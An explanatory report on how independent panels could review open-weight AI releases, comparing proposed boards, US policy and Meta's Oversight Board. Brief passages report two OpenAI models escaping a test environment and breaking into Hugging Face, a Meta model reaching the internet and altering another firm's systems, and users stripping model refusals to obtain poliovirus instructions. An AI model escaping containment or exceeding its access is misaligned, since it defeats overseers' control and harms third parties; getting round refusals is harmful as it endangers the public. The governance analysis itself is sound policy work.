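# Designs for independent expert panels that review open-weight AI releases

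## What would a release panel decide, and who decides now?

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the learned numbers that determine what the model does, and then run the model on their own machines and alter it. A release panel is a group of experts from outside the developer who review whether the weights should be published. Medicine and biology have long had committees for decisions of this kind, such as research ethics boards for experiments on people and biosafety committees for work with dangerous organisms. Open weights have no established equivalent, and for now the developer decides whether to release them.

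### Why publishing weights differs from launching a product

Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing and produces a file of numbers. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has 744 billion of them, according to AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*. Together they determine how the model ranks one part of its input against another when it produces an answer. Someone with the file and enough hardware can run the model but usually cannot rebuild it from scratch, because developers tend to keep back the training data and much of the code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids calling such models "open source" for that reason.

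Having the weights also makes it possible to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did. A hospital can use it to adapt a model to its own records without sending them to anyone else. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, chiefly the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards and standard tests often missed the change.

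*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" variants, which are copies whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that removing the refusals sometimes takes minutes. He cites a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who told a Chinese model modified in this way that he wanted to start a pandemic, asked it how to make poliovirus, and got an answer.

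A developer that discovers a problem with a closed model can block a customer or withdraw the model altogether, because the weights stay on its servers and customers send in requests. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes what a developer gives up by publishing the weights. It cannot revoke existing copies, and users can share them over peer-to-peer networks without its consent. By default, it also cannot see how anyone uses the model. Rules about who may have the weights are hard to enforce. Meta restricted access to its LLaMA 1 model in 2023, but the weights effectively became public. Licence terms seem no easier to enforce, given the allegation that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models despite an explicit ban.

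MacCarthy thinks people exaggerate when they say released weights can't be recalled. Most users download weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from a few large cloud companies, and a government can order all of these companies to stop offering a model. He is probably right about ordinary businesses, and right that the biggest models need hardware few people own. But such a ban only makes a dangerous model harder to get and run, and determined users, whom a panel would worry about most, would keep the copies they already have.

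### The rulings open to a panel

A panel could approve or reject a release. It could also approve it on conditions, ask for a delay, or let only a limited set of people have the weights.

A panel's conditions would have to be met before publication, since afterwards the developer has nothing left to withhold. A panel might require more testing, documentation that warns downstream users of known risks, or technical changes to the model itself. Such changes include "machine unlearning", which is meant to erase selected dangerous knowledge from the weights, and designs meant to resist tampering. Critics quoted by Özcan and colleagues say these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against a competent attacker, so a panel could not rely on them heavily at present. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, similarly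 steers developers towards safeguards and documentation before release, because nobody can easily monitor an open model afterwards.

Delaying a release helps only if someone uses the time. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to run more safety tests. Defenders could also use a delay, for instance to tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders before a model with strong biological knowledge is released.

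Limited access means giving the weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as some medical databases admit only accredited researchers. Özcan and colleagues suggest it for future models in high-stakes fields. This is not strictly an open-weight release, and anyone with a copy could leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA 1.

If a panel refuses publication of a model's weights, the developer can still sell access to the model from its own servers. Meta released Muse Spark, its first closed model, this way in April 2026.

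A panel can revisit a delay, a restriction or a refusal next month. It cannot revisit a release.

### The two mistakes

A panel can approve a model that does serious harm, or it can hold back one that would have done more good than harm. The last paragraph does not show that the first mistake is always worse, or that a panel in doubt should say no.

The relevant measure of harm is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If a web search or last year's open model gives a would-be attacker the same help, publishing another model adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, bioweapons and scams, and found that most earlier studies had never clearly measured marginal risk. They were writing about the models of early 2024, and models have changed a good deal since. AI Central, citing the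 research group Epoch AI, puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026, whereas a 2024 Epoch estimate put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

When reviewers assess marginal risk one release at a time, each new model looks acceptable against the last one, then becomes part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss, concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than other available models. Özcan and colleagues object that such a test aims at a moving target. Many small increases in risk, each approved, could add up to a large one, so a panel would also have to assess the cumulative increase from time to time.

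Withholding weights also causes losses, though they are harder to see. Kapoor and colleagues identify several. Outside scientists need weights to study how models work inside, and they need a fixed copy to repeat one another's experiments, which they lose whenever a company retires a closed model. Open weights also let firms keep confidential data on their own computers, and they spread control over what a model will and will not do beyond a few companies. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that they can run on devices that have to work when the network fails. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter making a broader case about competition and opportunity, which deserves some skepticism because the company earns so much from renting out the computers that run these models.

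The same hacking ability can help both attackers and defenders. The best single example is from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The company's own analysis counted 17,600 hacking actions over about four days, Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP*. Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese open-weight model to diagnose the attack and defend itself because the closed models' guardrails got in the way, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. If a panel had held that model back for being too good at hacking, the defenders would have had less to work with. One case proves little about the general balance between harm and benefit.

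A wrongful release is permanent, while a wrongful refusal lasts only until someone reverses it or another developer publishes something as good. With a four-month gap at the frontier and some developers outside any panel's coverage, a refusal may delay access by only months, though that can be worth a lot if defenders use the time. The two mistakes also differ in who gets blamed. A misused model makes headlines, and the reviewers who passed it would have to answer for it, but people are unlikely to complain to a panel about research that a refusal prevented. Left to itself, a panel would therefore probably lean towards refusal. A developer gains users and prestige but bears only part of the harm, so it leans towards release. Independence from the developer removes the bias towards release but not the bias towards refusal.

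### Who decides now

In most cases, a handful of people inside the company decide whether to release a model. Before releasing gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI fine-tuned it to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions, to see how dangerous an altered version could get. That is close to the test a panel would want, but OpenAI designed it, ran it and judged the result by its own internal framework. Within weeks, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have tested the models privately, but outsiders have no way of knowing. Meta published its Llama 4 models in 2025 with no public assessment against its own safety framework, which did not commit the company to publishing one. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, notes that one company may release, with minimal evaluation, a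 model that another considers too dangerous to release openly.

The United States now has a form of pre-release review by outsiders, but it does not cover open-weight models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government early access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the administration had finalised the resulting framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

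The administration has not published the framework's text, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but neither of those two terms is clearly defined. Various officials take part, and no single office is in charge. Reviewed models are kept in high-security environments with logs of who has access. The framework does not cover open models, and under one clause it cannot be read as restricting those already released.

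The White House has not explained the exclusion. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* offers two likely reasons: a safety review means little if anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards, and officials want American companies to build more open models to compete with Chinese ones. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion to a lobbying campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. In his account, the campaign aimed to stop restrictions on Chinese open models and won more than it needed.

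Companies that publish weights are unsure what the exclusion means for them. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), some observers say the exclusion spares firms a regulatory obstacle as they try to catch up with the leaders, while others fear that customers will move to closed models that have a government stamp of approval. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the rules.

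MacCarthy argues that the exclusion makes no sense on its own terms. His example is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because the testing company had misconfigured something, and then altered another firm's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) also reports. It would be strange for the successor to escape review because Meta plans to publish its weights.

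His answer to the point about removable safeguards is weaker. He says people can remove safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by training a copy on their outputs. That is true, but fine-tuning a closed model normally goes through the developer's own service, where the developer can watch and intervene. The gpt-oss case offered a better answer. If anyone can remove the safeguards, the reviewers should still test the model, but with the safeguards removed, and rule on that version.

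The exclusion may not last. Mitchell reports that officials told industry executives at the August 4 briefing they were considering adding open-weight models. Later that month, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back*, citing WIRED, described a change that would include open models once they reach frontier-level capability. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and as of early December 2026 there is no public sign that the administration has made the change. Even if it does, government officials would be applying secret criteria to models that companies choose to submit, which is different from review by an independent panel.

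### Seven ways to press a panel

If a release panel existed, a developer with a finished model would have money and a launch date at stake in its ruling, and at least seven ways to pressure the panelists. None of these requires bad faith. A manager trimming a budget or protecting a trade secret can do the same damage as one who wants a compliant reviewer. Any panel design has to guard against all seven, because a developer blocked from using one can use another.

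1. Choosing the members. A developer that makes the appointments can pick respected people whose views on openness it already knows, and never has to ask them for anything.
2. Dismissing them. A member who could lose the seat after an unwelcome ruling will remember that at the next vote. Declining to renew a term does the same job more quietly.
3. Cutting the money. The panel keeps its members and its formal powers but can no longer afford testers or computing, so it ends up ruling on the developer's own paperwork.
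4. Withholding information. The panel may see only the version with safeguards, or only the tests that went well. Bad news can also come late: Meta disclosed the Muse Spark 1.1 breach on August 5, nearly four weeks after it had opened the model to outside developers.
5. Imposing deadlines. The American review lasts up to 30 days, and officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public form. That makes the tests more realistic. It also means that the review starts when the launch date is near and every extra week costs the company money.
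6. Ignoring the ruling. The developer thanks the panel for its advice and publishes. With most products a regulator or a court could still step in afterwards, but with weights one disregarded ruling settles the matter for good.
7. Going to another reviewer, or to none. Where several panels exist, a developer can try them until one agrees. Where review is voluntary, it can skip the whole business, and under the present American framework a company that plans to publish its weights is outside the review from the start.

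## What panels have been proposed for AI releases?

Researchers have proposed outside bodies for AI releases since at least 2021, but few would decide whether a developer may publish a model's weights. Some would choose which researchers get early access to a model. Others would advise a company's directors, set safety thresholds or audit the developer's work. A panel that reviews open-weight releases could use parts of each of these designs.

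### Boards that decide who gets a model early

In February 2019 OpenAI published a smaller version of its language model GPT-2, with 124 million weights. It held back the full version, with about 1.5 billion, for another eight months, hoping to test for bias and prepare for misuse. This is now called staged release. During a staged release, the developer normally decides which outsiders may try the model.

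*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, warns that a developer that picks its own testers invites charges of favouritism and of managing its public image. The testers may also keep quiet about unflattering results for fear of losing their access. The paper suggests that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors should choose the testers from a wide range of disciplines and sectors. It also recommends giving auditors deep access, including to the training data and the model's gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would change the output.

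The proposal has only a few sentences on the board, with nothing on who would sit on it, who would appoint them or who would pay. The board would have no say over publication, which the Center generally favoured. The Center reasoned that well-resourced attackers could build a similar model anyway, so the harms to weigh were those from people who could not. It expected those harms to be spam, fake reviews and cheating on tests. That list was fair in 2021, but it now has to include instructions for making poliovirus, and more serious harms weaken the argument for publishing.

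A year later the same Stanford centre published a much fuller design. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, thought it wrong for each developer to set its release policy alone, because one careless release could harm everyone and because developers kept rediscovering the same harms separately. Policies at the time ran from broadly open release, at Meta and the volunteer group EleutherAI, to nothing but published papers for the largest models at Google and DeepMind. Liang and colleagues did not try to say which policy was right. They proposed a "foundation models review board" through which the field could work it out, in five steps:

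1. A developer posts a call for proposals, describing the models it has and the research it most wants to see.
2. A researcher sends in a proposal of two or three pages, with the goals of the work, the kind of access it needs, and a plan for handling ethical and security risks.
3. The board reviews it. The chairs assign the proposal to at least three board members, one of whom is the developer. They judge its scientific merit, its importance and the strength of its ethics statement, and they may question the researcher or negotiate over access. The chairs then recommend approval, rejection or deferral.
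4. The developer takes the final decision.
5. If the answer is yes, the developer gives the researcher the agreed access.

That access might mean the weights, an API through which outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's servers, or an arrangement in which the developer runs the experiment itself. In each case, the access is for a particular researcher. Liang and colleagues define "release" as research access and exclude launches to the general public, so the scheme would not stop a developer from posting the weights for everyone.

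The developer sits among the reviewers because the board judges researchers, and a developer that knows the model and bears the risk of a leak has good reason to take part. On a release panel, the developer would be the party under review, and the same rule would let it judge its own model and overrule everyone else. Liang and colleagues recognized part of this problem, writing that the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without any developers could become "untethered to reality".

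In Liang and colleagues' proposal, the main check on the developer is publicity, since the wider community will know if it departs from the board's recommendation. The developer doesn't have to give reasons, so this is weaker than "comply or explain", which requires a developer to either follow a recommendation or publicly explain its refusal. They also expected discussion to sometimes bring out new information and change the developer's mind. That seems plausible for a request from one academic, but much less so for a flagship model with a launch date.

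Their rule on related proposals would transfer well to release panels. It requires researchers who apply to several developers to link their applications so that the reviewers can coordinate. A release panel could similarly require developers to disclose any other panel they had approached, which would make forum shopping harder.

Their method of building norms would transfer less well to public releases of weights. Each decision concerns one researcher using one model for one purpose at one time, which makes it easy to judge, and general norms emerge from a series of these decisions. A public release has no particular user or purpose, so a panel would have to consider everyone who might download the weights.

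### Tiers of openness

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access instead of a choice between open and closed, with a model becoming more widely available as its developer demonstrates more safety. Most models would stay open to all. For frontier models that exceed the safety thresholds but have clear scientific value, only a limited group would get the weights. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox without holding the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may not fit any safe tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

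AI safety institutes, government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute that test advanced models, would do much of the expert work. They would develop the thresholds and the testing methods. One of their tools would be the safety case, a structured argument that sets out precise claims about a system, the evidence for each claim and the reasoning that connects them. Safety cases would be useful to a release panel because the developer has to give reviewers an argument they can challenge, not just test scores.

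Specialists in fields such as biosecurity or chemical weapons would work with the institutes continuously, rather than giving one-off advice as they tend to now. Özcan and colleagues point to the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses whether advances in chemistry affect the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also suggest pairing the institutes with national security agencies, so that classified information could shape the tests and the institutes could pass on guidance to other countries without revealing that information.

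Two studies of how AI might help someone make a biological weapon show why it matters which specialists sit on a panel. The US National Academies of Sciences and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, both concluded that AI could not yet do this without substantial human expertise. The National Academies looked mainly at specialised tools for tasks like designing proteins, and mentioned general-purpose models only as a possible future concern. RAND looked at general-purpose models and warned that they were fast approaching expert level in biology. Both judgements are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. But a panel drawn only from the people behind one report might well have ruled differently from a panel drawn from the other, even without pressure from any developer.

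The scheme does not clearly assign anyone to decide which tier a particular model belongs in. Institutes set thresholds, and developers keep a "staged-release playbook" and run the access channels. If a developer and an institute disagreed about a finished model, the developer would still have the weights and could publish them.

### Boards attached to a company

Scholars of corporate governance have examined how an AI company could set up an ethics board, whose basic job is to advise and monitor the company's directors on ethical questions. They divide the design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making, and resources.

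A board could review individual releases by assessing a model's risks itself, checking someone else's review, or commissioning a new one. It might also set a general release strategy, such as releasing powerful models through an API by default.

The choice of legal structure involves a tradeoff between access to information and independence. Members of an internal board are employees who know whom to ask, but management can fire them or close the board. An external board is a separate legal body, usually tied to the company by contract. It is harder for the company to pressure, but it sees only what the company chooses to show it.

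Existing boards have between five and 22 members. Larger boards can take more cases and cover more kinds of expertise, and a single conflict of interest matters less on them. The scholars propose that the board choose its later members. A member could be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision.

They warn that a board with too high a quorum or voting threshold may be unable to decide anything. For a release panel, deadlock would allow the release if the developer may publish unless the panel objects, but would delay it under a standstill, which bars release during review. Whoever drafts the voting rules therefore also decides whether the panel will tend towards wrongful releases or wrongful refusals.

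The board's resources are money, information and outside help. A company that pays the board directly can use the payments as leverage, so the scholars prefer indirect funding, such as a trust that the company funds several years ahead. They also expect information from the company to arrive late, incomplete or buried in long documents, and advise the board to check it against reports from internal auditors, outside assessors and whistleblowers, though these sources have biases too.

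The scholars conclude that no one design suits every company, that having the right people matters most, and that few companies would accept a strong external board because it would limit their power. Companies can also bypass a board. In 2022, nine of the 11 members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board.

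Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, do commit themselves. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether posts on Facebook and Instagram stay up. They were answering an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for legislation and industry self-governance. They agree that legislation is necessary but expect it always to trail a generation behind the technology, so they want AI companies to set up independent bodies as well. At a minimum, such a body should have:

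- funding that the company cannot take back;
- members with fixed, staggered terms, whom no one can remove except for cause;
- members from around the world;
- published decisions with reasons;
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change, and a duty to act on it;
- a clear line between binding decisions and advisory recommendations, with a public response from the company to both.

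Yoshino and Lemos also say that the body must control its own membership. Most items on their list protect against a particular kind of pressure. Irrevocable funding stops a company from cutting off the body's money, staggered terms and for-cause removal protect members who vote against the company's wishes, and requiring a public response makes it awkward to ignore a recommendation. They hold Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of that company's directors, to the same standard, and object that its governing agreement is secret and its trustees serve one-year terms.

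They recommend the design of their own institution, which they call a work in progress. They also don't specify what the body may see. That is a small gap for a content board, whose members can read the disputed post, but a release panel has to run its own tests, and the developer holds the AI model, the existing results and usually the computers.

They also want the body to apply standards that the company can't change for convenience. In an interview with Lawfare, Yoshino compares the Oversight Board's work to judicial review, with Meta's own rules serving as the statutes. The Board tests decisions against those rules and against international human rights law. A release panel would have far fewer standards to apply. Human rights law does not settle how much help with virology is too much. The company's own safety framework might, but the company can usually rewrite it.

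Suzanne Nossel, a third member of the Oversight Board, makes a related complaint about the "constitution" in which Anthropic describes the values it wants its model Claude to hold. She objects that the document gives users no rights and contains no procedure for settling conflicts between its aims (Oversight Board, *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*). In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) later assessed what oversight of frontier AI would require, again drawing on her experience on the Board. The full Board then addressed AI companies in an open letter of 1 October, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the Board told them that any oversight body needs a diverse membership, cannot work in isolation, and must be independent of the companies it oversees.

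### Evaluators and auditors

Open letters were popular in 2026. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four of them, including one from a project that Pielemeier's organisation, the Global Network Initiative, helps to lead. All four treat independent oversight as essential, but their priorities differ, their organisers worked separately, and few people signed more than one. Sunshine FM's *Suddenly everyone's discovered stationery*, a newsletter on the same trend, describes an open letter as "a remarkably cheap way to create an institution", since nobody has to write bylaws.

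Of the proposals, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) covers independence in the most detail. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems. Several frontier companies had said they wanted outside evaluators working inside them, and the document sets out the signatories' terms. Under these terms, no frontier company should own or govern an evaluator, or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings. Each company should take in several evaluators with different expertise and let them report disagreements with one another or with the company's staff. The evaluators should publish their methods, their findings and the nature of their access.

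A release panel could adopt these rules almost unchanged, especially the one about reporting disagreement, which makes it harder for a company to cite only its most favorable evaluator. But evaluators only report findings, and someone else has to decide what to do about them. Under the letter's terms, a company could still release the weights after three evaluators had found its model dangerous and published that finding.

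*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recommends that outside auditors, whether government departments, private experts or a mixture, examine a model before its developer open-sources it. If audits are voluntary, developers may give access only to auditors they favour, who are less likely to expose embarrassing failures. The paper therefore suggests that governments consider making audits mandatory for large and potentially dangerous models.

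### Bills in Congress

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the US House of Representatives dated 2 June, would have private auditors called independent verification organisations examine frontier developers. ArcaMax reports that each large developer would have to retain an auditor licensed through a federal centre for AI standards, and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety requirements. Large developers would also have to publish how they judge catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage.

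The draft bill's audits would come after training, and no federal agency could veto a release, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The government would set standards and oversee the auditors, with $100 million a year to do it. The draft includes funding and penalties, which most academic proposals lack.

In July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill based on one part of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill pending in committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a standard for reviewers to apply, which Yoshino's comparison with judicial review needs. It counts a developer's risk mitigation as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh its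 catastrophic risk. A panel that used this test would have to weigh the benefits of release, which might offset its natural tendency to refuse.

According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Commerce Department would know who owns each auditor, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the companies they audit. Regular checks on auditors are a good idea, and none of the academic proposals includes them. The commentary also lists unauthorised access to model weights among the incidents that would count as critical even if no one came to harm. A company that publishes its own weights has authorised the access, so this provision would cover the theft of weights but not their open release.

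A 2025 bill comes closest to requiring legal approval before publication. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an Energy Department evaluation programme for models above a very high computing threshold. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy a model, "including open-source release", unless they complied. This would give evaluators better access than any panel proposal does. But as Biometric Update describes it, a developer that cooperated fully would meet the condition for deployment whatever the evaluators found, and the evaluators would work for the government.

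In practice, the government has come closest to ruling on a release. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first limited its closed model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then launched it broadly after the administration gave what Axios called a green light on 8 July. A proposal in Just Security rejects both this route and company self-review. It calls for oversight independent of governments and corporations, spread across independent boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users. This would make the whole system harder to capture, but it would also make it less clear who decides whether a particular model can be released.

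### What the proposals leave blank

The table compares the proposals for standing reviewers. It omits the bills, which give the work to commercial auditors or officials. A blank cell means the proposal does not address that point.

| Proposal | Seats | Force | Funding | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release board (Center for Research on Foundation Models) | A neutral third party, or federal auditors | Chooses who gets early access | | Gradients and training data, for the auditors it admits |
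| Review board (Liang and colleagues) | Academia, industry and civil society; the developer is one of at least three reviewers | Advisory; the public learns when the developer departs from the advice | | Researchers' proposals |
| Tiered release (Özcan and colleagues) | AI safety institutes with domain experts | Standards, ideally enforceable | Developers pay for the controlled access channels | Safety cases; classified data in one version |
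| Company ethics board | Technical, ethical and legal experts, inside or outside the company | Advisory, or binding through a contract or special shares | The company or philanthropists, preferably through a trust | What the company shares, checked against other sources |
| Oversight body (Yoshino and Lemos) | Global membership that the body itself controls; fixed, staggered terms | Binding decisions and advisory recommendations, with a public response to both | Irrevocable | |
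| Embedded evaluators (AI Evaluator Forum) | Several independent organisations | Published findings | No payment that depends on findings | Systems, incidents and company practices |

The two proposals with blanks under funding come from academics who wanted to open models up to research and had no particular reason to expect a developer to try to cut off the board's money. The proposal with a blank under access comes from two members of a board that mostly rules on posts its members can read. Each group guarded against the pressures it knew. A panel built on Liang and colleagues' plan could run out of money after its first unwelcome ruling, while one built on Yoshino and Lemos's list could be well funded and secure but dependent on whatever tests the developer chose to show it.

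A complete row in the table doesn't necessarily describe a strong proposal. The ethics board's row has no blanks because the scholars list the options for each choice, including weak ones. Under the tiered approach, developers would pay for verified downloads and sandboxes, which is not the same as paying for reviewers.

Almost none of the proposals address timing, so the table has no column for it. But without a standstill, which bars release during review, a model can be released before the panel finishes. Liang and colleagues come closest to proposing a standstill. They call for a waiting period and a safety standard before a model passes from approved researchers to the general public, but they give their board no power to enforce either.

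## What does the record of Meta's Oversight Board show?

Yoshino and Lemos recommend their own institution, Meta's Oversight Board, to AI companies. Unlike most of the other designs, it has a track record. The Board issued its first decisions in January 2021 and now covers Threads as well as Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the Board and has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts. A release panel funded by a developer would have a similar arrangement, but its decisions would be far harder to undo.

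### From Meta's money to a ruling

Meta does not employ the Board's members. Its money reaches them in three steps:

1. In October 2019 Meta created a trust. It puts money into the trust and chooses the trustees, who are between three and six individuals and one trust company.
2. The trust owns a company, Oversight Board LLC. The individual trustees also manage the company, together with the Board's co-chairs.
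3. The company signs contracts with the members, pays them, and employs the staff who prepare cases.

The Oversight Board's 2023 company agreement bars the trustees from interfering in the selection of particular cases or in decisions. The trustees oversee the budget and formally appoint the members.

Meta had more influence over the Oversight Board's membership at the start. Under the Board's 2023 charter, it picked the first co-chairs and then chose the other members jointly with them. Now a committee of members looks for candidates, the whole Board votes on them, and the managers have 30 days to appoint or reject each one. The Board had 20 members in July 2026. Meta no longer picks members, but people it approved helped pick their successors, so a release panel set up this way would probably reflect its founder's preferences for some years.

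Under the Oversight Board's June 2025 bylaws, a panel of five members hears each standard case. Staff assign them at random from the available members, with at least one from the region the post mainly affects, and the Board does not publish their names. The panel sends its draft decision to the full Board, and a majority of the Board can send the case to a new panel. The Board may take up to 90 days to decide whether to hear a case, and it aims to rule within 90 days of announcing that it has taken one. Urgent cases have a 30-day limit and skip the full-Board vote.

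Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in total. A term renews automatically if the member is eligible, wants to stay and has met the duties in their contract. The trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, and never for a decision about content.

The code's grounds for disqualification are broad. They include anything that "casts doubt on your moral character" or creates a reputational risk to the Board. A trustee who wanted to remove a troublesome member could interpret these grounds loosely, and nobody can change that part of the code without Meta's consent.

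Meta keeps the most control over what the Board may look at. The Board cannot review private messages, marketplace listings, spam or anything on WhatsApp unless Meta decides otherwise. It also cannot review cases where a ruling could expose Meta to criminal liability or government action. Meta decides which cases these are, but must give the Board its reasons. For the cases it hears, the Board gets the post, its history and Meta's reasons for the decision. The Board can ask for more information, but Meta can decline on legal, privacy or safety grounds, or if it judges that the Board does not reasonably need the information.

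Meta can rewrite the article of the bylaws that lists its own commitments if it consults the Board and the managers agree. It needs the consent of two-thirds of the Board's members to take away a power the Board already has. Nobody can amend the charter without Meta. On paper, the Board's powers are therefore hard to reduce and can't be expanded unless Meta agrees.

### What an irrevocable grant protects

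Meta cannot take back money it has already paid into the trust, so Board members still get their fees if they order Meta to restore a post it would rather keep down. But the clause of the bylaws that makes the grants irrevocable also lets Meta read the trust's annual reports, judge how well the Board is working, and set future funding accordingly. When the money runs low, the trustees have to ask Meta for more.

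The protection therefore weakens as the money runs out. Suppose a developer paid three years of a release panel's costs into such a trust. In the first year, the panel could refuse a release without worrying much about its budget. In the third, its staff would know that their jobs depended on the next grant, and that the company would decide on it with the latest rulings fresh in mind.

Meta committed $130 million to the Oversight Board when it launched and another $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for the next three years. At the Board's fifth anniversary in late 2025, its funding was secure only up to 2027.

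In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Platformer's sources said that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year and signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs, and Meta was sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions.

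All of this happened even though the Board had an irrevocable trust. Presumably the cuts fell on money that Meta had not yet paid in. The trust does not protect that money, so a pledge of $30 million a year can still be cut.

On 28 May the Board announced that Meta had agreed to provide more funding. Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, said in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that the money would go into the trust and secure operations through 2028. Reuters reported in *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) that the Board had not disclosed the amount. MediaPost, citing Reuters, puts it at $13 million, which would last about five months at the 2024 rate of spending.

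Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, relays from the technology site Engadget that the Board had received only half of its reduced funding for 2028 because talks about its future were continuing. Withholding part of a grant during a negotiation gives Meta leverage, whatever its motives.

Tolomia also reports that the Board has received more than $280 million from Meta and issued more than 200 binding rulings. That is very roughly $1.4 million a ruling. The true cost per ruling is lower, since the money also pays for policy work and some of it must be for future years. Still, a release panel that ran its own tests would probably not be cheap either.

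### Rulings and recommendations

The Board issues binding decisions on particular posts and non-binding recommendations about Meta's policies. Meta has seven days to carry out a decision, unless doing so would break the law, and 60 days to respond publicly to a recommendation.

In *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?*, an interview by Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026), Yoshino says that Meta has always obeyed the Board's binding decisions. The hardest test came in 2023, when the Board ordered Meta to remove a video it had wanted to leave up, in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence. Yoshino recalls that the members waited anxiously because Hun Sen could have shut down the country's internet or expelled Facebook, but Meta took the video down.

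This is good evidence that a company can keep a voluntary promise even when doing so hurts it. But most of the rulings were easy for Meta to follow. Yoshino himself describes many of the cases as obvious errors that moderators had missed, and Klonick, a law professor who followed the Board's creation from inside the company, says Meta is happy to reverse such mistakes. A developer told not to publish a model it has spent months and a great deal of money training would have a much stronger reason to avoid complying than Meta has when told to restore one post.

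Yoshino thinks the Board's recommendations have mattered more than its rulings. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, reports that Meta has implemented 75% of the more than 300 recommendations the Board has issued. Yoshino and Lemos say, more carefully, that Meta adopted roughly 75% "either whole or in part".

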